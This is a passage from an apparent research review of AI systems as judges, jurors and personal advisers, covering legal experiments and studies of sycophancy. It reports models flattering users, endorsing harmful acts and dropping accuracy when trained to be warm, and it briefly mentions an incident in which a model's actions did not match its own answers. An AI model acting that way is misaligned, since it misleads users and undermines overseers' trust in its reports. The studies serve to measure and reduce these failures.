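The evidence for the well-known result on judges is limited. The study had 31 judges and four versions of the case, so only about eight judges read each version. The precedent was also weak, so a judge could perhaps reasonably decline to follow it. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. Judges may respond to sympathy in a war-crimes case and not in a traffic case, but the first result may also be partly due to chance.

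### GPT-4o decides the appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, so it resembled the students. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a press report, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students did so in 85%.

The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide as the judges had. They describe these attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited. One prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to take sympathy into account. Neither prompt worked. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

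The two failures mean different things. When GPT-4o predicted the panel's ruling, it wrongly forecast other people's behaviour. Posner himself has suggested that published opinions leave out the influence of sympathy, so this error is not surprising if GPT-4o learned about judges from them. When it dismissed the sympathetic facts, it was right about the law, because the researchers had chosen facts that were legally irrelevant. It would be unfair to call this a lack of compassion. To find out whether GPT-4o can give sympathy appropriate weight, researchers would need a case in which the law makes sympathy relevant.

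Posner and Saran lean towards thinking that following the law more closely made GPT-4o a worse judge. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes their two reasons. The first is that GPT-4o decided much as students do, and hardly anyone thinks students are better judges than professionals. But a professional can be better than a student at most of the job and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. Experience in court may even make ignoring it harder, if it teaches judges to trust their impressions of people.

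Their second reason is that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. This is Aristotle's case for equity, but it fits this experiment badly because the judges' decisions varied with how likeable the defendant was. The unsympathetic defendant risked losing the benefit of a precedent in his favour, which would not look like equity from his position.

Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, gives a more formalist account of judging in a conversation with the law professor Nancy Rapoport. If the law and the evidence compel an unwelcome result, Norton says, "I will hold my nose and do it", though perhaps with a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. Norton adds that bankruptcy judges have a limited power to "do equity", and that hearing the evidence has often changed the ruling they expected to give. This account may well be accurate, but the judges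 in the war-crimes experiment also wrote formalist reasons, so a judge's own account isn't enough to show how much sympathy matters.

### Which state's law applies?

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 judges. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed an accident with links to more than one state, known as a "choice of law" question. Some judges had to apply a rule and others a standard. A rule might require the law of the place of the accident in every case, while a standard might require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which leaves more to the judge's discretion.

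GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about what chance would produce if they had two states to choose from. This agrees with Klerman and Spamann's conclusion that there was at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge who applies a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. That excuses some of the 48%, but not departures from the rule. Some judges also got facts or law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

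GPT-5's perfect score here is impressive, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model can read character, because the right answer depends on matters such as where the cars collided and where the parties live. A court can reach that answer without asking what the driver knew, whether he was frightened or whether he is sorry. GPT-5 did worse than chance on the SimpleToM questions about whether people like Mary had acted reasonably, where the answer does depend on what someone knew.

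GPT-5's consistency also depended on the question having a clear answer. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes experiments on appeals that had divided real judges in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis had four language models of varying quality act as advocates and write arguments for each side. They assigned the advocates to sides at random and collected 24,000 decisions from 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model in a different set-up. An AI judge that decided only on the merits would have sided with each advocate about half the time. All 20 favoured the better advocates. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

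Nobody has run this test on human judges, who may be just as easy to persuade, and a better advocate sometimes wins because the argument is better. Still, the finding limits how far AI judges can be called "formalist". GPT-4o and GPT-5 ignored who the parties were when the law was clear, but the AI judges depended heavily on how well somebody argued when it was unclear. Someone like GH, who may have an excellent excuse and no lawyer, could lose before such a judge for reasons unrelated to her character.

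### Simulated jurors

Juries have traditionally been freer than judges to let feelings influence their decisions. *Heart Versus Head* quotes an American court that wrote in 1897, "Tears have always been considered legitimate arguments before a jury". Some lawyers now rehearse their cases before juries of language models to find out which version of a client's story works best.

Wu (2026) built a benchmark called JuryBench to test such juries in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 controversial criminal cases, and for each case it wrote two defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. It also wrote a courtroom statement of about 15 sentences for each defendant and profiles for 12 jurors, from very conservative to very liberal. A practising lawyer checked the cases and sent 67 back for rewriting. In one case, a woman stabbed her partner once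 during a fight, killing him. She tells the jury that he had been threatening her for weeks and came at her with a bottle, and that she is sorry beyond words.

Twenty models then played the jurors and made 432,000 decisions, some with the defendant's statement and some without. For each case they could acquit or choose from a list of charges. An expert had rated the severity of every charge from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crimes. Ratings up to 5 are misdemeanours, and anything higher is a felony, which typically carries more than a year in prison. Wu defines the statement effect as the drop in severity when the juror has the defendant's statement:

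*statement effect* = *severity without the statement* − *severity with it*

If a juror convicts a man of a crime rated 9 without his statement and of one rated 6 with it, the effect is +3. A negative effect means that he would have done better to keep quiet. These are the results for five of the models, including the two at the extremes:

| Model | Average effect | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged |
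|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model, and the statement raised average severity for 15 of the 20 models. The average changes are small on a 15-point scale, but they combine many cases in which the verdict stayed the same with a few in which it changed completely. Some of those changes may be random variation in a model's answers.

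Wu also had 12 Americans without legal training decide 25 of the cases, first without the statement and then with it. Their verdicts stayed the same 70% of the time, became more lenient 13% of the time and became harsher 17% of the time. The average effect was −0.29, well within the models' range of −0.92 to +0.50 on the same cases. The comparison is rough because there were only 12 people, and someone who has just given a verdict may be reluctant to change it, whereas the models had no earlier verdict to change when they decided the second version. It still suggests that people, like models, can give harsher verdicts after a tearful statement.

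A harsher verdict can also be fair, because a defendant's statement contains evidence as well as feeling. In one case, a woman who had concealed a murder weapon explained that she was protecting her family from retaliation. A Gemini 3 Flash juror convicted her without this explanation and acquitted her with it. A juror should consider such an explanation because it may excuse what she did. But a defendant who says he is sorry for what happened may also be admitting that he did it. Both the models and the 12 people sometimes treated remorse as an admission, and the people's verdicts were harsher when the statements were more remorseful. Remorse matters mainly at sentencing, but a juror deciding on a verdict has good reason to ask what the defendant is sorry for.

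The jurors' own backgrounds mattered more consistently than emotion or remorse. Wu gave each juror an ideology score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal), and scored each defendant on the same scale by which kind of juror would feel closer to them. The background fit is the product of the two scores, so a juror at +3 has a fit of +12 with a defendant at +4 and −12 with a defendant at −4. For most models, jurors with a better fit responded more favourably to the statement, and no model showed a statistically significant effect in the other direction. One GPT-5 Mini juror wrote, "As a mother I feel deep compassion", and found the defendant's fear for her baby credible.

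The models were playing jurors when they showed this favouritism, which resembles the partiality that Bloom dislikes in human empathy. Each prompt included a juror's biography and the statement that this background "may affect your decision", so a model that favoured people like its character was acting in role. JuryBench shows that models predict jurors will favour people like themselves, which is useful to a lawyer who wants to anticipate a jury. It is much weaker evidence that the same models would favour anybody if a court asked them to judge without a biography.

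Wu also fitted a more complex formula, in which emotion, remorse and background fit could strengthen or weaken each other's effects, but its estimates are too unstable to rely on. For GPT-4o Mini, the estimate is +8.3 for background fit alone and −7.9 for fit combined with emotion. Large estimates with opposite signs usually mean that the factors overlap too much for the formula to separate them. With that caveat, the formula suggests that statements with both emotion and remorse win more leniency than statements with only one.

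AI jurors can also be more lenient than a judge. In October 2025, UNC School of Law staged a mock trial based on a real juvenile case from North Carolina. Prosecutors argued that a 17-year-old Black student had assisted a robbery by being present and standing where he did. The judge in the real case had convicted him quickly, but ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all voted to acquit. One trial is weak evidence, and the law professor who designed it had defended the student in the real case. Still, it shows how much a verdict can depend on whether a judge or juror infers intent from where the defendant stood.

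### Virtuous victims and prestigious defendants

Liu tested five models from 2025 without giving them a role to play. One test looked for the virtuous-victim effect, which psychologists have found in people. A student, Lucia, lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves identically in both versions, but every model rated her character higher when the classmate broke the iPad. DeepSeek V3.1's rating rose by half a point, as people's ratings do. The other four models' ratings rose by more, up to 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

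People think less well of a victim of sexual assault if she first consented to intimacy and then asked the man to stop. Liu reports that no model did this. But only two versions of ChatGPT gave usable ratings for both kinds of victim, and both versions gave every victim the maximum rating of 9, which could hide a difference.

The other tests concerned the halo effect, in which one impressive trait colours unrelated judgements:

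| What changed | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| The company accused of discrimination is prestigious | Pays 3 times as much | Pays 1.6 to 3.0 times as much |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | About 8 months longer in prison | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

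The models were mostly less biased than people, if all of these effects are biases. A court may reasonably punish the doctor more severely, because stealing from patients is an abuse of trust. Giving weight to the university that employs a witness is more clearly a bias, because the employer is weak evidence of whether this defendant is fit to stand trial.

The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem for defendants than a bias of half a point. Liu ran each prompt ten times and found death-sentence ratings that ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards against the prestigious company ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The evidence for each effect also comes from a single story, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers about prison or death sentences.

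### Mitigation at sentencing

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was. The researchers suggest that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than people.

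This accuracy measure favours sentences near the average. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The average is 8, and the judges are on average 2.4 years away from it. A model that always says 9 is only one year away, so it scores as more accurate than the typical judge. It would score just as well here if it gave 9 years to every violent offender, remorseful or not. The researchers treat the average as a minimal standard because nobody knows the correct sentence. The judges' disagreement about identical files is also an injustice. But two cases are not enough to show whether a model adjusts the sentence to the person.

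Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *ChJGBench*. They gave nine models the facts of real Chinese cases, 1,022 of them criminal, and had the models write the court's reasoning and judgment. One measure was whether the model recognised a defendant's mitigating circumstances, such as voluntary surrender, confession, remorse, compensation or the victim's forgiveness. Six leading general-purpose models scored between 0.96 and 0.97 out of 1.

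They did less well on the length of the sentence. If the court gave *b* months and the model gave *a*, the score is

1 − |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

A model that gives 24 months where the court gave 32 scores 1 − 8/32 = 0.75. The same six models averaged between 0.72 and 0.79, so they were typically off by roughly the same proportion. The scores for recognising facts and for sentencing measure different things, and human judges might not match each other's sentences any better, so these results don't necessarily show another gap between recognising a fact and using it.

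The high scores for mitigation are also easy to explain, because the models worked from a court's written findings of fact, which may state outright that the defendant confessed and paid compensation. Wu similarly objects to using judgments to simulate trials, because judges write up the facts after deciding the case. The models had to recognise remorse in the text without judging whether it was sincere, which people can't do reliably either.

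### When sympathy is legally relevant

In an appeal where sympathy had no legal role, GPT-4o disregarded it, and newer models recognised remorse and restitution in Chinese cases where the law makes them relevant. These results come from different models and legal systems, so they may not be comparable. If they are, they suggest that models can take account of personal circumstances when the law names them. That is good judgement within limits, and it would protect an unlikeable defendant better than many judges would.

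A system that looks only for recognised kinds of mitigation would not be enough in a case like *Woodson*, because nobody can list in advance everything that might count in favour of a man who faces execution. Woodson had not surrendered, confessed or compensated anyone, so the system might find no mitigation, but a sentencer could still have thought the coercion he described was a reason to spare his life.

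Researchers could test whether a model responds to sympathy appropriately by giving it the same fact when it decides the verdict and again when it decides the sentence. Suppose one version of Woodson's file says that he wept for the cashier's family, and another leaves this out. A good judge would reach the same verdict on both files, unless Woodson's tears amounted to an admission, but might give him a lighter sentence if the file showed his remorse. A model would be too soft-hearted if it changed the verdict out of pity, and too rigid if it never changed the sentence. The coercion, by contrast, should be able to affect both decisions, first as a possible defence and then as mitigation.

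None of these experiments makes that comparison. The Chinese cases would be a practical place to start, because researchers could delete a confession or a payment to the victim from the facts and see whether the model gives a longer sentence. Deciding how much longer it should be is harder. The law often requires judges to consider remorse without specifying how many months it should take off a sentence, so researchers would have to give the same pairs of files to many judges and accept that they will disagree.

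## How do data and design choices change these abilities?

Whether a defendant was likeable made no difference to GPT-4o's decisions, which could be because of its training text, OpenAI's fine-tuning, or the prompts Posner and Saran wrote. Developers choose the training text first, then the examples and rewards for fine-tuning, and finally the prompts and procedures used with the finished model. Each choice can change how well a model judges people, sometimes by accident.

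### What court opinions leave out

Posner's explanation is the gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they actually reach them. He calls this the "paradox of the official story", according to the University of Chicago Law School's report of the April 2026 lecture. An opinion cites the statute and the precedent but doesn't mention that the judge disliked the defendant, and the judge may not know how much that mattered. A model trained on opinions learns which reasons judges give, so it may learn formalism even though judges don't decide cases that way.

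Some evidence fits this. Law students also learn the law largely by reading opinions, and they too followed the precedent in the war-crimes appeal. But pre-training text probably also includes court reporting, judges' memoirs and a century of scholarship arguing that judges are not formalists. In negligence cases, models' judgements followed the public's idea of what is reasonable rather than the Hand Formula in the textbooks, so models don't always adopt the official account of the law. Fine-tuning is another possible cause. If developers reward correct and impartial answers, a model may learn to ignore a defendant's charm whatever its pre-training text contained.

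An experiment could separate these explanations. Some developers publish a copy of their model from every stage of training. Researchers could give the four versions of the war-crimes appeal to the copy that has had only pre-training, and read its decision from the probabilities it assigns to "uphold" and "overturn". They could then repeat this with the later copies. If the defendant's character affected the first copy's decisions but not those of the later copies, fine-tuning would have caused the formalism.

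Researchers could test the effect of the training text by taking two identical pre-trained copies of a model and training one further on published opinions. The other would get the briefs and outcomes of the same cases without the judges' reasons, so it could learn what influences judges only from what they decided. If Posner is right, sympathy should affect the second copy more, and it should also better predict how a panel will vote. Posner doubts that a model's stated reasons produced its decision, so the researchers should compare the decisions and ignore any opinions the models write.

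### Whose families the text describes

Opinions are a small part of the text a general-purpose model learns from, and the rest affects what it treats as normal in a family or a quarrel. GH's partner took all her maternity pay, which readers of a British advice column would probably recognise as a sign of control. But in plenty of households, one person looks after everybody's wages and nobody is afraid. A model could suspect abuse in an ordinary family if it learned mostly from advice columns, or overlook it in GH's if it learned mostly from accounts of households like these.

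Outsiders often can't check what a model has learned from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small models because their developers had published unusually full details of the training. But one of the three, Tülu 3, is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training text is not public.

Researchers can instead test the finished models, but many of the tests draw on the same narrow range of languages and populations. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models' verdicts on personal disputes with votes on an English-language Reddit forum, and their experiments recruited only people in the United States. They accept that the votes may reflect the norms of one population, although verdicts from paid online workers led to similar results. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language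 Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a move from English tests towards multilingual ones, but their example, ToMBench, covers only Chinese and English.

A better test would vary language and setting separately. Researchers could write one family quarrel about money, set it in Leeds and in Lagos, present each version in English and in Yoruba, and ask both models and people from the two cities who was at fault. If a model's verdict changed with the language within one setting, differences between the families could not explain the change.

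### Warmth and accuracy

Many developers fine-tune their models to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this changes. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

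The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, about 11 when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when the user combined a wrong belief with an emotion. In the researchers' illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely answers that it is a sphere, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees with the user.

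Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, accuracy fell by at most 3 points and sometimes improved. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Telling a model in its prompt to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

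Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in how people write. People who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns their kind phrases may also learn to avoid contradiction. The warm models did worst when a user expressed an emotion along with a mistaken belief, as GH would have done if she had told a chatbot in 2016 that she felt guilty and that it was probably normal for her partner to keep her money.

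The main experiment used questions with factual answers, and the researchers call their evidence on personal advice early. They don't claim that warmth must reduce accuracy. They suggest training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but no one yet knows whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

### One side of a quarrel

When people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, the model has only the user's account. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. Voters there had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the vote went against the writer, though individual voters will sometimes have disagreed. When given statements about plainly harmful acts, such as copying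 a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a side.

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the approving model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the adviser was human changed these effects. Warm wording therefore seems to do little harm by itself, but training a model to use it may change what the model says.

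The approving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. This is a failure of perspective-taking, even if the model understands the user perfectly. Suppose GH's partner had written that GH was hopeless with money, that he had to manage her pay, and that she had stopped speaking to him. A reply that he sounded exhausted and had been very patient might describe exactly how things looked to him, but it would treat his beliefs as fact. This is the reverse of the mistake young children make in the popcorn test, when they assume that someone else knows what they know.

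To judge the partner fairly, a model would also have to work out how things looked to GH, using only what he chose to mention. Often it couldn't do this confidently, but it could still ask whether she had agreed to the arrangement or what she would say if she were there, and it could refuse to judge her until it knew more.

Models can sometimes judge users more independently than they do when replying to them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they judged the same actions differently when replying to the person responsible than when evaluating the actions independently. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that models affirm either side of the same moral conflict, depending on who is asking.

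The problem can get worse as a conversation goes on. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) compared requests for romantic advice with versions told from the other partner's perspective. Models' first replies to the two versions differed modestly, but later replies differed more as the models became more likely to accept the user's premises and moral position. This happened much less with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-5 Mini.

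A model should change its verdict when new facts justify it. If GH added that the bank's letters had gone to her old address, that would be a good reason to blame her less. *SWAY* (2026) separates such changes from sycophancy by keeping the facts the same and varying only how certain the user sounds, so any change in the verdict is due to the user's apparent confidence.

The effect of a single conversation is less certain than Cheng and colleagues' results suggest, because they compared approving replies with disapproving ones. Some of the difference may come from people who felt criticised and reconsidered. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking. Cheng and colleagues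 report that people often read neutral replies as approval, which would make such a difference harder to detect. People may also become surer of themselves without thinking worse of the other person.

### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them, and that developers train models on those preferences. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring sycophancy in their three models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models had learned to imitate example replies. These are their scores for social sycophancy, in per cent:

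| Model | After pre-training | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Sycophancy was already close to its final level before preference training began. The researchers measured sycophancy in three ways on each of three models. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a later stage, when its developers rewarded it for answers that a program could check.

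Human preferences may still be partly responsible. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so the small models could have learned the habit from them. Yang and colleagues also used each model's activations to find a direction linked to sycophancy. In all three models, preferred replies activated this direction more than rejected ones did.

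But the datasets that activated this direction most were all collections of example replies. They were often about named characters and often included cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that friendliness and agreement are hard to train separately. The scores in the table also count validating the user's feelings as sycophancy, although raters value such validation in replies to people in distress. So part of the rise in these scores may be the same change that makes AI replies seem compassionate.

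To reduce sycophancy, developers would probably have to check the example replies for flattery as well as change how raters compare replies. But all three models are small, and larger ones may learn sycophancy differently.

### Training theory of mind and empathy directly

Researchers have also tried to improve theory of mind, often without changing the model. Chen and colleagues describe a two-step method called SimToM. The model first picks out the events in a story that a particular character knows about, then answers the question from those events alone. In Mary's case, those events would include the sealed can and the walk to the cashier but not the mould. If models did the first step perfectly, they would get nearly full marks on some existing tests.

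Another method, SymbolicToM, keeps a separate record of what each character believes and of what each believes about the others' beliefs. It has worked for questions up to the third order, but the number of records multiplies with each further layer. Five characters require five records at the first level, 20 at the second and 80 at the third. Both methods leave the model with less information to ignore, so their success does not show that it has become better at taking someone's perspective unaided.

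Fine-tuning could in principle produce a more lasting improvement. Some methods in Chen and colleagues' survey combine fine-tuning with inverse planning, which infers the beliefs and goals that would best explain what someone did. GPT-4o made such inferences inconsistently in the experiments with boxes and films. But most methods in the survey target questions about beliefs, so they may do little to improve answers to questions about motives.

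A model rewarded only on stories in which a character is mistaken could learn to assume that every character is, a tendency some reasoning models already have. Developers would therefore also need stories in which the character knows the truth. Gains on one kind of question may also fail to carry over to another, as happened when Saxena and colleagues gave a small Llama model example questions with answers.

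Developers can train models for empathy on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of about 25,000 conversations covering 32 emotions. Fine-tuning on it made models' replies more empathetic by both automatic scores and human ratings, although early models still fell short of people. Because the set is small, researchers later had one model write more conversations and a second, trained on EmpatheticDialogues, select the best. Models trained on the enlarged set did better still.

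That success may be narrower than it looks, because the original conversations set the standard for the new ones. A model could learn to write excellent replies in the style of EmpatheticDialogues without getting better at noticing what frightens a particular patient. Rewarding replies for seeming empathetic could also cause the problem that Ibrahim and colleagues found, since a comforting mistake may be rated higher than an unwelcome fact. A better reward would require replies to be both kind and correct. Developers would then have to test the model on people and problems unlike those in its training.

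### Writing a character down

Some developers write a document describing the character they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should behave, including that their guidance should be honest and respect people's right to make their own decisions. The document affects the models only once the company uses it in training, and Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one way it has done so.

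The researchers began with about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people had asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. People also argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when people argued with it (18% against 9%). Anthropic suggests that a model trained to be helpful and empathetic is less able to stay neutral under this pressure when it has only one side of the story.

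The company then created artificial conversations with the same kinds of pressure, such as a user who criticises Claude's first assessment or adds a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. The researchers tested the resulting models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects, which suggests that the training carried over to them.

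In one of these conversations, a user asked whether some text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, switched its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is good perspective-taking because it separates how the messages would look to someone else from how the user felt while writing them.

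Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, since many other things changed between the two models. Claude models also did most of the grading, and staff checked only a small part of it by hand. If Claude models all fail to recognize some forms of taking sides, the training could fail to correct them and the test could fail to detect them.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts more emphasis on control. It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task, and it requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A bank's agent that followed this code could presumably only refer GH's case to someone with the authority to remove her default, however good her excuse. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication, so it is evidence of the company's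 intentions, not of how its models behave.

Independent researchers have tested parts of the idea. Ibrahim and colleagues in effect tested character training when they tried to change only a model's manner and also made it less accurate. The replays of the UK AISI incident, in which Claude Mythos 5's actions did not match its answers, were in effect another test.

A more direct test would use real disputes in which both people wrote their own accounts. Outside researchers could give a model each account separately, check whether its two verdicts were compatible, and ask both people whether it had understood them.

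### Instructions and blind copies

The easiest remedy for bias is to tell the model to avoid it, but this can backfire. *SWAY* tested six models and found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy can increase it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found something similar with race and gender. They asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each question had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and one version that mentioned neither.

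If *p* is the probability that a model answers "yes", its log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Christian and Mazor measured how far the log-odds moved, in either direction, from the model's answer when it really didn't know the person's race and gender. A shift of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. These are the average shifts:

| What the prompt asked for | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
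|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a version of the case without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

All four instructions reduced the models' systematic preference for some groups over others, but they also moved the answers further from the blind ones. They often made "yes" more likely for everybody, and a lender would not want an instruction about fairness to change how many loans it grants.

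Withholding the information worked better. Christian and Mazor let each model send the case to a fresh copy of itself, without the irrelevant details, and read the copy's answer. The models did not use this option reliably. Even when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and it sometimes left a "he" or "she" in the version it sent. When the researchers supplied the blind copy's answer themselves, the models mostly adopted it, and sycophancy also fell sharply. When a model overruled its blind copy, it favoured the user despite having seen the blind answer.

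Like SimToM, this method removes information instead of instructing the model to ignore it. For a quarrel, the software could call the two people A and B to hide from the copy which of them was asking, but the copy would still have only one person's account. Somebody also has to decide which details are irrelevant. GH's gender should make no difference to her bank, but her account of the abuse should, because it is her excuse. Software that removed everything that might arouse sympathy would remove that account too.

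### Explanations, questions and trial loans

A better model still can't use facts that nobody has given it. Knowles and colleagues, who criticised systems built to be distrustful, propose that developers build in "humble trust". This means doubting whether the data are complete, being curious about people the system would refuse, and being willing to spend money to avoid distrusting people who deserve trust. They argue for these measures but do not test them.

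The simplest measure is to let people explain themselves. But a model trained only on repayment may count GH's letter against her, so a bank could keep the letter out of the forecast and have a language model read it separately for a possible excuse. A sycophantic model may agree with whoever is using it, so it may accept GH's story if she types it into the bank's chatbot but doubt it if a clerk pastes in her letter and adds that it sounds like the usual story. The bank should therefore test the model with true and false stories, each presented in both ways.

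A system can also keep requesting evidence until it is certain enough to decide. Knowles and colleagues cite a method that does this and treats both groups and individuals more fairly. But a credit model can estimate with high confidence that people with GH's record have an 80% chance of repaying, and so never request any evidence from her. The method would help her only if the system took into account its uncertainty about whether she has an excuse. It might then ask when she moved and compare the date with the bank's record of when it sent its letters.

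Knowles and colleagues suggest accepting some applicants who would otherwise be refused, to collect the missing evidence about them. Suppose a bank is about to refuse 200 people because its model gives each an 80% chance of repaying, but it instead lends to 20 of them at random. About four will default if the model is right, but only about one if the true chance of repaying is 95%. If the model is right, one default or fewer would happen only about 7% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to doubt the model. Knowles and colleagues also cite a method that starts with a lenient threshold and makes it stricter as evidence accumulates.

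Such trials can harm people, since anyone who defaults gets a worse credit record, and a court that released dangerous defendants at random would put others at risk. The trials also improve only the forecast, which might help GH, but the bank still would not know whether she was to blame.

The last measure is to have the system report when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. Knowles and colleagues expect people to be better than AI systems at seeing someone's situation from the inside and recognising excuses, but whether they are depends heavily on their working conditions. The person would need time to ring GH, access to her letter as well as her score, and the authority to disagree with the system, which the large landlord's sympathetic employee lacked. A bank could test whether handovers help by sending a random half of the unclear cases to staff who have this time, access and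 authority, then comparing how often valid excuses are recognised in each half.

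## Would an equally skilled AI judge still lack something?

Most of the faults researchers have found in AI judges are failures of skill, which developers may fix. If they do, an AI judge might reach the same verdicts as a good human judge. It would recognise GH's excuse and give sympathy exactly as much weight as the law allows. Some legal scholars think such a system would still be unfit to judge people. Others think nobody would still have a good reason to object.

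*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) belongs to the second group and proposes the Henry Test for deciding when an AI judge is good enough. An AI system and several experienced judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads them without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the human judges' opinions do. The panel can look for compassion as well as legal skill. Volokh accepts that a machine may be incapable of compassion, but thinks defendants can get the compassionate judgments they need from a judge that lacks compassion.

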